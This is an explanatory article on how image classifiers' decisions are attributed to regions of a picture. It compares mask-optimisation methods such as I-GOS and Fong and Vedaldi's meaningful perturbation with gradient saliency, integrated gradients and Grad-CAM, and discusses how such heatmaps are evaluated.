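# Finding the image regions a classifier depends on by optimising a mask: I-GOS, related methods and the contrast with gradient saliency

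## What does it mean for a classifier to depend on a region of an image?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for every class on a fixed list. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the list has 1,000 classes. Neither these numbers nor high accuracy shows why the classifier scored a picture as it did. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) describe the usual worry in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. If polar bears are the only animals in the dataset that appear in snow, a classifier can get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear.

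Mask optimisation is one way to find which part of an image a classifier's decision depends on. It adjusts a mask over the image to find the smallest region whose removal changes the decision, or the smallest region that preserves the decision on its own. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out the approach for single images. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, developed a version called I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency).

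### Class scores, heatmaps, masks and baseline images

The class score is the number a classifier gives to one class for one image. It comes in two forms. The network first computes a raw output for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns all the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

The difference matters because a class's softmax probability can change even when its logit does not. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second logit rises to 2, the first class's probability drops to 0.5, though its logit is still 2. Qi and colleagues usually use the logit as the class score during their search but evaluate the results with softmax probabilities. They observed that uncovering more of an image sometimes lowers the probability of the correct class, because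 the newly uncovered part contains features of another class.

A heatmap ranks the parts of an image by their importance to a class score. In *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), for example, the image classifier ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. That heatmap was made by changing the image and recording what happened to the score. Other heatmaps are made from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, a method called gradient saliency.

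Changing the image requires a mask, a grid of values from 0 to 1 laid over it, where 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it. Values in between blend the two. If x is the image, m the mask and b the source of the replacement pixels, then the edited image at each position u is

m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · b(u)

Some authors count the other way: in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), 1 marks a pixel as masked.

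The picture b is the baseline image. It is needed because every pixel must have some value, so a region can only be removed by replacing it with something else. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. Qi and colleagues also require the class score on the baseline image to be close to the lowest the classifier can give, and in practice they use a heavily blurred copy of the original.

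No replacement for a region is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may supply evidence for grass, and so raise the score of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blur is less likely to add misleading evidence, but it leaves much of the original evidence in place in scenes made up of large smooth areas, such as a seashore. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that the results of these methods have meaning only relative to choices like this one, and ask researchers to report those choices. This also applies to masks, where saying that the classifier depends on a region always means that the score changes when the chosen baseline replaces that region.

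### Two questions with different answers

A classifier can depend on a region in two senses, and we can test both by using a mask to replace part of the image with a baseline and running the classifier on the result. In the first sense, the decision fails when the baseline replaces the region. In the second, the decision holds when the baseline replaces everything except the region. Fong and Vedaldi call the searches for such regions the deletion game and the preservation game. Dabkowski and Gal use the terms smallest destroying region and smallest sufficient region.

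The same region does not always answer both questions, as we can see from a classifier whose input has only two patches. Each patch has the value 1 when present and 0 when the baseline replaces it, and both are present in the image. We compare two possible rules for the class score.

| Patches kept | Score = max(x₁, x₂) | Score = min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

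Under the max rule, one patch is enough to preserve the decision, so destroying it requires removing both. Under the min rule, the classifier needs both patches, so removing either one destroys the decision. The image and the original score are the same in both cases. Someone who tested only deletion would report a large region for the first classifier and a small one for the second, while testing only preservation would give the reverse.

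*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) puts the two questions into formulas. Write f(x) for the score on the whole image, f(S) for the score when only the region S remains, and f(∅) for the score when nothing remains. With absolute difference as the measure of distance and a single baseline image, S is sufficient to within a tolerance ε if

|f(x) − f(S)| ≤ ε

and necessary to within ε if the score without S is about as low as the score on the baseline:

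|f(everything except S) − f(∅)| ≤ ε

Under the max rule, a region made of patch 1 alone passes the first test perfectly, since both scores are 1. It fails the second test as badly as possible, because the score stays at 1 when patch 1 is removed, while the baseline score is 0. The general reason is that a sufficient region can leave out other important evidence.

Photographs can also behave much like the max rule. Dabkowski and Gal ran both searches on a picture of seals. The smallest sufficient region was a small patch showing parts of one seal's face, including whiskers. They remark that even a person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier still gave "seal" a probability above 90%. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture.

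The two-patch classifiers are monotonic, meaning that adding a patch never lowers their score. Every destroying region must therefore overlap every sufficient region, since a sufficient region left untouched would still support the decision whatever else was removed. Image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, took a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46 and found a small set of pixels that yields "ladybug" by itself. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another), the answer changed to "adolescent newt". With all the pixels back, it was "ladybug" again. So a region that is sufficient on the bare baseline may stop being sufficient when a little more of the real picture is added.

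The definition also depends on what counts as keeping the decision. Kelly and Chockler's basic definition requires only that the class stay in first place. In their photograph of a washbasin, which ResNet50 recognises with a probability of 0.6, the smallest set of pixels that passes this test gives the class a probability of just 0.04, which can still be the highest among many classes. A much larger region gives a probability of about 0.76, higher than the whole photograph does, and masking that region out changes the answer to "toilet seat". Testing the label and testing the score can therefore lead to very different regions in the same picture, so a claim that a region "suffices" is hard to judge without knowing which test was used.

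### The deletion score and the insertion score

A heatmap gives a ranking of pixels rather than a single region, so researchers need a way to answer the two questions for the whole ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the pair of scores now in general use. To compute the deletion score, one removes the pixels step by step, most important first, and runs the classifier after every step. The score is the area under the curve of the class's softmax probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because with a good ranking the evidence is removed early and the probability falls fast. To compute the insertion score, one starts from the baseline image, adds the original pixels in order of importance and again takes the area under the curve, but here higher is better.

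Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the full image, then 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after removing 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. Straight lines between these points divide the area under them into four strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.65, 0.25, 0.075 and 0.025. The heights add up to 1, so the deletion score is 0.25. A worse ranking of the same image's pixels might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The average heights are then 0.85, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.15, so the score is about 0.54.

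The two-patch classifiers show that the deletion and insertion scores measure different things. If we treat the classifiers' outputs as probabilities and remove or add one patch at a time, the max rule gives a deletion curve of 1, 1, 0 and an insertion curve of 0, 1, 1. Both areas are 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion. Under the min rule both areas are 0.25, which is good for deletion and poor for insertion. No heatmap can improve these scores, because the patches are interchangeable and their order makes no difference. The scores are useful for comparing heatmaps of the same classifier on the same images, but comparing them across classifiers mixes the quality of the heatmap with how each classifier combines evidence.

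The scores also depend on the baseline image, which supplies the replacement for removed pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set the removed pixels to a constant value, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings. For insertion, they began with a blurred canvas, because a classifier may classify an oval piece of photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Qi and colleagues found that this blur did not always bring the class probability down to 0, so they used a stronger one for both scores. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image. Its insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.727 in the test by Petsiuk and colleagues and 0.564 in the test by Qi and colleagues, which used 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Qi and colleagues attributed the difference to the blur. Scores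 from different papers are comparable only if the replacement is the same, and papers still use different ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which presents a new preservation method, fills the removed pixels with the average of each colour channel.

Scoring a heatmap by degrading image regions in the order it ranks them predates these two scores. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes two curves, one from disturbing the most relevant regions first and one from disturbing the least relevant first, and measures the heatmap's quality by the area between them.

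### From sliding patches to a single mask

The deletion question goes back at least to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across an image, ran the classifier at every position and mapped the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the network's top layer responded to the lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the class score more.

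This procedure, which came to be known as occlusion, is easy to understand and needs no access to the inside of the network. But its results depend on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports maps for squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a fair compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A more basic problem is that the square covers only one place at a time. Under the max rule, covering either patch alone leaves the score at 1, so the occlusion map shows no drop anywhere, even though the score depends only on those two patches. A photograph with two seals far apart could produce a blank map too.

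Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for the parts of an image that are enough to preserve its correct classification. They divided each image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss lowered the correct class score least, until the network got the scene wrong. What remained just before that point was roughly the minimum the network needed. When they used segments that people had outlined and named, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Because removals accumulate, the procedure captures some joint effects, but it never restores a segment it has removed. Suppose the score is 1 if patch 1 is present or if patches 2 and 3 are both present. Removing any one of the three leaves the score at 1. If the procedure happens to remove patch 1 first, it ends with patches 2 and 3, although patch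 1 alone would have been enough.

Testing every combination would give the answer, but there are too many to test. Even a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells allows 2⁴⁹ ways of keeping and removing cells, about 560 trillion, and each would need its own run of the classifier. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* notes that finding the best small region is NP-hard for general classifiers, so no known efficient method always finds it.

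Fong and Vedaldi therefore let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their search adjusts all the values together over about 300 small steps, lowering the class score while keeping the removed area small. Because the same mask can fade distant regions at once, the search can find two patches that affect the class score only when both are removed, which a sliding square misses. At each step, the search uses the gradient to work out how a slight change in each mask value would alter the class score.

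## What does a gradient saliency map measure, and what does it miss?

A mask search computes a fresh gradient at each of its steps. Gradient saliency computes a single gradient, at the unaltered image, and displays it as the heatmap. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They started from a much simpler classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

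f(x) = Σᵤ w(u) · x(u) + constant

Here the size of the weight w(u) shows how strongly pixel u influences the score. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves roughly like one. If d is a small change to the image x, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σᵤ g(u) · d(u), where g(u) = ∂f/∂x(u)

The derivative g(u) takes the place of the weight. If it equals 3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.03. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit as the class score and set each pixel's brightness by the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a given small change would move the score most.

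One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the maps take very little computation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still recommends gradient methods for rapid inspection and debugging. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and replacing a region with a baseline is usually a large change.

### Gradient times input

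Fong and Vedaldi's more basic objection is that the derivative g(u) of the weighted-sum classifier equals w(u), so the heatmap is the same for every image. Suppose a two-pixel classifier has the score 3x₁ + x₂, and an image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5. The second pixel contributes the entire score of 5, but the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher. The map shows the classifier's general sensitivity to each pixel and ignores what is in the image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that deep networks reduce this problem without removing it, and that it may explain why gradient maps are diffuse, with strong responses in places that hold no obvious information.

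The simplest fix is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. In the example this gives (0, 5), which is exactly how much the score would fall if we set each pixel to zero. For a deep network, the product is only a first-order estimate of that fall, as *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out.

The same formula comes out of the mask. If we differentiate the class score with respect to m(u) while the mask still keeps the whole image, the result is

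g(u) · (x(u) − b(u))

which is gradient times input when the baseline b is zero everywhere. So gradient times input estimates what would happen if a mask began to fade each pixel a little. Whether the estimate still holds once the pixel has gone depends on how the score behaves in between.

### When the class score has levelled off

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the estimate fails completely. It uses the ReLU, a function common inside image classifiers that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. The score is

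f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This score rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0. Deleting x, the model's only feature, lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the score depends on it entirely. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore assign the feature no relevance.

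Real networks have many flat stretches like this one. A softmax probability levels off near 1 when the classifier is confident, and a ReLU that receives a negative number has a derivative of zero even if its zero output affects the result. Shrikumar and colleagues saw the effect in a network that processed DNA sequences, where the positive class required both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Gradient times input missed GATA, while their method, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both.

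Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the image:

IG(u) = (x(u) − b(u)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x(u) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline image b to the image x. The integral is the average gradient along that line. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the score falls when the feature is removed. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at separate points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at between 20 and 300.

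The match is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the score on the image and the score on the baseline:

Σᵤ IG(u) = f(x) − f(b)

With a single feature, completeness determines the attribution, because that feature must receive the whole difference in score. With more features, it fixes only the total, and how a method divides that total can mislead someone who wants to know what deleting a feature would do. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the score min(x₁, x₂) with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Yet setting either input to zero would reduce the score from 1 to 0. An older rule from economics, which averages over every order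 in which the inputs might be added, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other, but a value of 0 for x₂ is clearly wrong as a guide to the effect of deleting it.

### Why integrated gradients still gives diffuse maps

On photographs, the maps from integrated gradients remain scattered and hard to read. One cause is that the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x(u) − b(u), its difference from the baseline. If two pixels both have an average gradient of 0.01, but one differs from the baseline by 0.9 and the other by 0.05, the first gets 18 times as much credit. Qi and colleagues used a grey baseline and found false positives wherever the photograph was very light or very dark. The formula can also give too little credit. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel always receives 0, so the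 map could give no credit to the blackest parts of a black sheep, even if its blackness made the classifier report a cow.

The gradients along the line are a further source of noise. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) cites earlier work that attributes this noise to the strong curvature of the class score, which lets a few points with very large gradients dominate the sum. It also attributes noise to the part of each short step that runs at right angles to the gradient, since only the part along the gradient changes the score. The method therefore divides each step's change in score among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Across 11 image classifiers, this improved three versions of integrated gradients on several measures of heatmap quality.

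The correction also changes what the values mean. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ rises by 2 while x₂ falls by 1. Integrated gradients gives 2 and −1, the exact effects of the two changes. The rule in *IDGI* gives 0.5 for each. Both pairs sum to the total change of 1, but the second *IDGI* value doesn't show that the change in x₂ lowered the score.

### Cleaner maps and what they leave out

Other methods avoid the noise by moving away from the pixels. The best known is Grad-CAM, which takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned filter responds at every position of a coarse grid. For each feature map Aₖ, the method differentiates the class logit with respect to every cell and averages the results into one weight αₖ. The heatmap is then

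ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

where the ReLU keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. In the VGG network the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. *Grad-CAM* acknowledges the limits of this. The heatmap easily finds the cat in a picture, but it is too coarse to reveal why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

*Grad-CAM* recovers the detail by multiplying its heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient as usual, but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps are crisp, and the combined picture for "tiger cat" shows the animal's stripes and pointed ears. This does not establish that the network recognised the cat by its stripes.

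Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a reason to doubt this. They proved that guided backpropagation on a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters returns approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen, even though the network has learned nothing. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise, as it should be. They also tested a trained VGG-16 on a picture of a tabby cat. When they switched from the winning class to randomly chosen classes, the plain gradient map changed greatly, while the guided map stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation therefore looks good largely because it partly reconstructs the photograph. In the combined picture, Grad-CAM's coarse map may depend on the class, but the sharp stripes could come mostly from the photograph.

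These results favour the plain gradient, because its maps respond to the class even though they are noisy. Researchers still disagree about the source of the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. It removes the noise with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from about 50 randomly perturbed copies of the image.

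Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the noise reflects the network's real sensitivity to fine detail. Networks built from ReLUs respond to tiny details and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so an accurate map of their gradients should look grainy. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends, with the ReLU as the sharpest case. They measured graininess by expected frequency, which is higher when a map contains more fine detail. On all three datasets, sharper bends led to grainier maps. For a network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with a smooth replacement (both in the paper's scaled units). Integrated gradients on the ReLU network scored 0.396, so averaging along the line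 did not reduce the grain.

This is good evidence that the grain comes from the network, but not that every bright pixel matters to the decision. For example, a class score might contain a small ripple, 0.001 · sin(1000x), where x is the value of one pixel. The ripple can never change the score by more than 0.002, but its derivative swings between −1 and 1. A gradient map would show the ripple prominently and measure its slope correctly, even though deleting the pixel might make almost no difference to the score.

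Mehrpanah and colleagues also measure how far each cleaner method departs from the original network, using the change in expected frequency. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM departed by 0.041 and no other method by more than 0.003. The plain gradient's departure is zero by definition, because the other methods are compared against it. The measure therefore shows how much a method smooths the gradient, but it does not show whether the smoothed map would predict the effects of deletion better or worse.

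Changing how the network is trained can also produce a cleaner map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, produces sparser gradient maps that change less when someone adds noise to the image. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during this training made the gradient maps even more stable, without worsening their results on a test that removes pixels in order of importance. This approach is useful only to people who can choose how to train their classifier. Retraining a classifier already in use would not explain it, because the retrained network is a different model and may depend on different parts of the image.

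### Adding the same number to every logit

All these methods also require a choice between the logit and the softmax probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the logit has a serious weakness. Take any function h of the image and add it to the logit of every class:

z̃(k) = z(k) + h(x)

Adding h(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax formula by exp(h(x)), which cancels. The new classifier therefore gives every image the same probabilities as the old one and makes the same decisions. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of h, which can be any differentiable function. If h is 50 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the derivative of every logit at that pixel goes up by 50, and the heatmap may well highlight a corner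 that has no influence on any decision.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on an altered VGG19 network. Heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the picture, while those computed from the probabilities were the same as before the alteration. The heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer, so using a late layer, as in Grad-CAM, does not prevent the problem. Integrated gradients is also vulnerable when it uses logits. By completeness, its values add up to the difference in the logit, which now includes h(x) − h(b).

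That network was altered on purpose, but ordinary training could in principle produce the same problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could end in models with identical outputs near an image but very different logit gradients. The usual training loss doesn't rule this out, because it depends only on the probabilities. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks are far from arbitrary. To explain why, Srinivas and Fleuret treat exp(z(c)) as the model's implicit estimate, up to a constant factor, of how common an image is among pictures of class c. The logit gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of that class. In their experiments, gradient maps became more structured when training brought this estimate closer to the real distribution of images, and less structured when training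 moved it further away. If they are right, a logit gradient can look sensible while revealing little about why the model preferred one class to another.

Researchers had reasons for choosing the logit all the same. Simonyan and colleagues, who also generated images to maximise a class score, found that one can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The probability also levels off. With two classes, its gradient is

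∂p₁/∂x(u) = p₁ · (1 − p₁) · (∂z₁/∂x(u) − ∂z₂/∂x(u))

The subtraction in the last bracket cancels any shared h, so the manipulation does not affect the probability. But the factor p₁ · (1 − p₁) falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.001 at 0.999. This only rescales a single gradient map, but it matters more to a mask search, which weighs the gradient of the class score against a fixed penalty on the size of the removed region.

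Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested getting both advantages by adjusting the last layer's weights so that each class is measured against the average over all classes. The quantity to explain is then z(c) minus the mean of the logits. A shared h cancels here too, and no softmax flattens the gradient. The evidence on which score works better in practice is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested models with planted backdoors and found that Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

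Mask methods have the same weakness when they optimise a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret name a 2019 method by Fong and colleagues as an example, and I-GOS is another when it searches with the logit. On the classifier with the manipulated corner, such a search could choose the top left pixel as its smallest destroying region, because darkening that pixel lowers the logit sharply while barely changing the probability. The original search of Fong and Vedaldi minimises the softmax probability, so it would not have this problem. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which remove pixels record the change in probability or accuracy. The deletion score already does this, so a mask that only exploited a shift shared by all the logits would score poorly.

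## How does the search for the smallest decisive region work?

Before a search can delete anything, someone has to decide what goes in the deleted region's place. Fong and Vedaldi wanted plausible edits, such as the same scene without the object, but they had no way to generate them for an arbitrary photograph. They used three substitutes. Two blend the photograph with a baseline image, which is either an average colour or Gaussian noise drawn separately for every pixel. The third is blur. Here the mask sets how strongly to blur the photograph at each position, using a Gaussian of width

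σ(u) = 10 · (1 − m(u))

A pixel with mask value 1 stays sharp, a value of 0.5 gives a blur of width 5, and a value of 0 gives the full width of 10. (The formula in the 2017 paper has m(u) in place of 1 − m(u), which would blur exactly the pixels that the mask should keep.)

### The deletion and preservation objectives

Let f(m) be the softmax probability of the class on the image edited with mask m. The deletion objective is to find the mask that minimises

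λ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + f(m)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask deletes, and λ is the price of deleting one more unit. The preservation objective puts the price on what the mask keeps and minimises

λ · Σᵤ m(u) − f(m)

Fong and Vedaldi solve both versions by gradient descent. In the deletion version, fading pixel u a little lowers the probability at a rate of ∂f/∂m(u) and raises the size penalty at a rate of λ. Each step therefore fades the pixels whose derivative is larger than λ and restores the others, up to a mask value of 1.

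With the two blending operators, the first step alone is a form of gradient times input. Later steps add information because they recompute the gradient on a partly deleted image. Suppose the classifier's score is max(x₁, x₂). Once patch 1 has faded slightly, the score depends only on patch 2, so the next step fades patch 2. Patch 1 is then the larger again, and the two fade in turns until both are gone, provided λ is below 0.5. A single gradient would not show that the score stays high when only one patch is removed.

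### Masks that fool the classifier

In this simple form, the search often finds masks that hide nothing relevant. Fong and Vedaldi show a cup that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, recognises with high confidence. They searched for one mask that would lower the probabilities of the top five classes under all three replacement operators, and found highly structured swirls along the cup's rim. In another photograph, with a constant colour as the replacement, the mask put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole visible. With the masks applied, GoogLeNet no longer recognised either picture correctly.

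Such a mask is called an adversarial mask because it changes the class score by creating an unnatural pattern, not by hiding the evidence. In a subtler example from Dabkowski and Gal, a mask alters a photograph of a tabby cat so faintly that a person can barely see the difference, yet the classifier stops recognising the cat. That mask would reveal nothing about how the classifier recognises cats if it were read as a heatmap. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) explains that this is because an adversarial mask may act through completely different activations in the network, which need not be related to the features behind the original classification.

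The size penalty does not prevent this, and can even favour it. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so that its logit has a lead of about 4.6 over the other. The image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176. Suppose that fading a pixel by 2% reduces the lead by 0.0002 for half of these pixels, and that the effects add up. Fading all 25,088 of them by 2% then reduces the lead by about 5 and brings the probability down to about 0.4. The size penalty counts this as deleting only 1% of the image (25,088 × 0.02 ≈ 502 pixels), although every part of the object is still clearly visible. A mask that covered the object would usually have to delete much more.

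Adversarial examples work the same way. An attacker looks for a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A mask search is a similar optimisation, but it can only move pixels towards their replacements. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group behind I-GOS, notes that the problem gets worse as the mask's resolution rises, because more mask values give the search more ways to build a pattern that fools the classifier. It attributes the problem to the networks' training, which makes them reliable only on images similar to the natural images they learned from.

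### The full objective

Fong and Vedaldi respond by making such patterns difficult to form. Their full objective is to minimise

λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average over τ of f(M, τ)

The first term is the size penalty again. The second is the total variation penalty, where ∇m(u) contains the differences between a mask value and its neighbours, and each difference is penalised after being raised to the power β. In the third, M is an enlarged and blurred version of a small mask, and f(M, τ) is the class probability when the image has shifted by τ pixels relative to the mask. These small shifts, called jitter, are random in size and direction, so a good mask has to work on average across them. A mask that covers a dog's face still covers most of it after a shift of three pixels, but swirls that have to line up exactly with the rim of a cup probably stop working.

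The standard settings use a mask of 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold to the image's 224 by 224 pixels and smooths with a Gaussian of width 5. The shifts are whole numbers of pixels from 0 to 3. The replacement is blur, which produces fewer artefacts than noise or a constant colour because it creates no sharp contrasts. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, runs for 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3. The search starts from the smallest circle in the middle of the image whose blurring lowers the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would.

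If the size penalty sums over the 784 values of the small mask, deleting the entire image adds only 784 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.08, to the objective, while the probability can fall by as much as 1. The size penalty is therefore weak, and it mainly restores cells whose deletion barely changes the probability.

The total variation penalty depends heavily on β. With β = 3, a jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells contributes 1 to the sum, while four steps of 0.25 contribute 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06, so the penalty favours regions with soft edges. A checkerboard of zeros and ones on the 28 by 28 grid has 1,512 neighbouring pairs and would add about 15 to the objective, far more than any fall in probability could offset. But a faint checkerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.9 would add only about 0.015. Because the penalty barely discourages faint patterns, the method also needs to smooth the enlarged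 mask. This smoothing would almost completely flatten a checkerboard this fine.

### What smoothness prevents and what it hides

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured how much smoothness helps. They ran an edge detector on the original and masked images, counted the edges that appear only in the masked one, and divided that count by the number of edges in the original. On 500 ImageNet photographs, this "hallucination score" was extremely high for preservation masks without smoothness constraints, one of which produced an artificial barn. The score was close to zero for the very smooth masks of a 2019 method by Fong and others.

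This is strong evidence that smoothing removes invented edges, but weaker evidence that it removes adversarial masks altogether, because an edge detector could miss a change as faint as the one in the tabby cat picture.

A smooth mask cannot separate a fine pattern that the classifier needs from an irrelevant one in the same place. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of a child playing a harp, in which a smooth mask cannot keep the strings and remove the child behind them. Their own method, ShearletX, breaks the image into edge-like components of various sizes and orientations and masks those instead. They prove that, for idealised continuous images, masking these components cannot create new edges. In the harp photograph, ShearletX keeps the harp and removes the child, which suggests that the classifier can recognise a harp without a player. ShearletX takes about five times as long as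 the smooth masks.

To avoid searching for a mask for each new image, Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to produce one in a single pass, at more than 100 images per second. They say the search usually takes more than 100 steps and overfits to each image, so it needs a heavy total variation penalty and gives blurry, imprecise masks. During training, they replaced the removed regions with a blurred copy of the image half of the time and with a random colour and noise otherwise, so the network could not adapt its masks to a single replacement. In theory the network could still learn to produce adversarial masks, but they argue that this is hard to do for images in general.

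The resulting masks are much sharper, and many follow the outline of the object. These neat outlines may come partly from the masking network itself, which is built on a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and so can recognise objects without the classifier. However, the masks still depend on the classifier, since those for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, are larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

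### Testing whether the deleted region is small

Anyone can check a finished mask by editing the picture and running the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this for a photograph of a truck, where another heatmap method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it considerably.

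They also ran two tests on many images. The first checked whether a mask depends on its exact values. They blurred each mask further and thresholded it to zeros and ones, then applied these simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet pictures with all three replacement operators. As the masked regions grew, the class probability fell quickly with every operator, including noise and constant colour, which the original search had not used. An adversarial mask would probably fail this test, because the simplification destroys fine patterns and the new replacements would produce different ones.

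Fong and Vedaldi's second test measures minimality. They applied a series of thresholds to each heatmap and drew the tightest rectangle around the region that remained at each one. They blurred the inside of each rectangle and recorded the drop in softmax probability as a share of the drop from blurring the whole image. They then looked for the smallest rectangle that achieved 80, 90, 95 and 99% of the whole-image drop. At all four levels, their masks led to smaller rectangles on average than the competing heatmaps.

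A plain blurred rectangle leaves little room for an adversarial pattern, so this result is reasonably good evidence that the masks locate something important. But it only ranks the methods against one another, and a smaller region might have been enough in any of the pictures. Rectangles also work poorly when the evidence is scattered. If a picture shows two seals at opposite ends of a beach, any rectangle around both includes the sand between them.

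### How the penalty decides what "smallest" means

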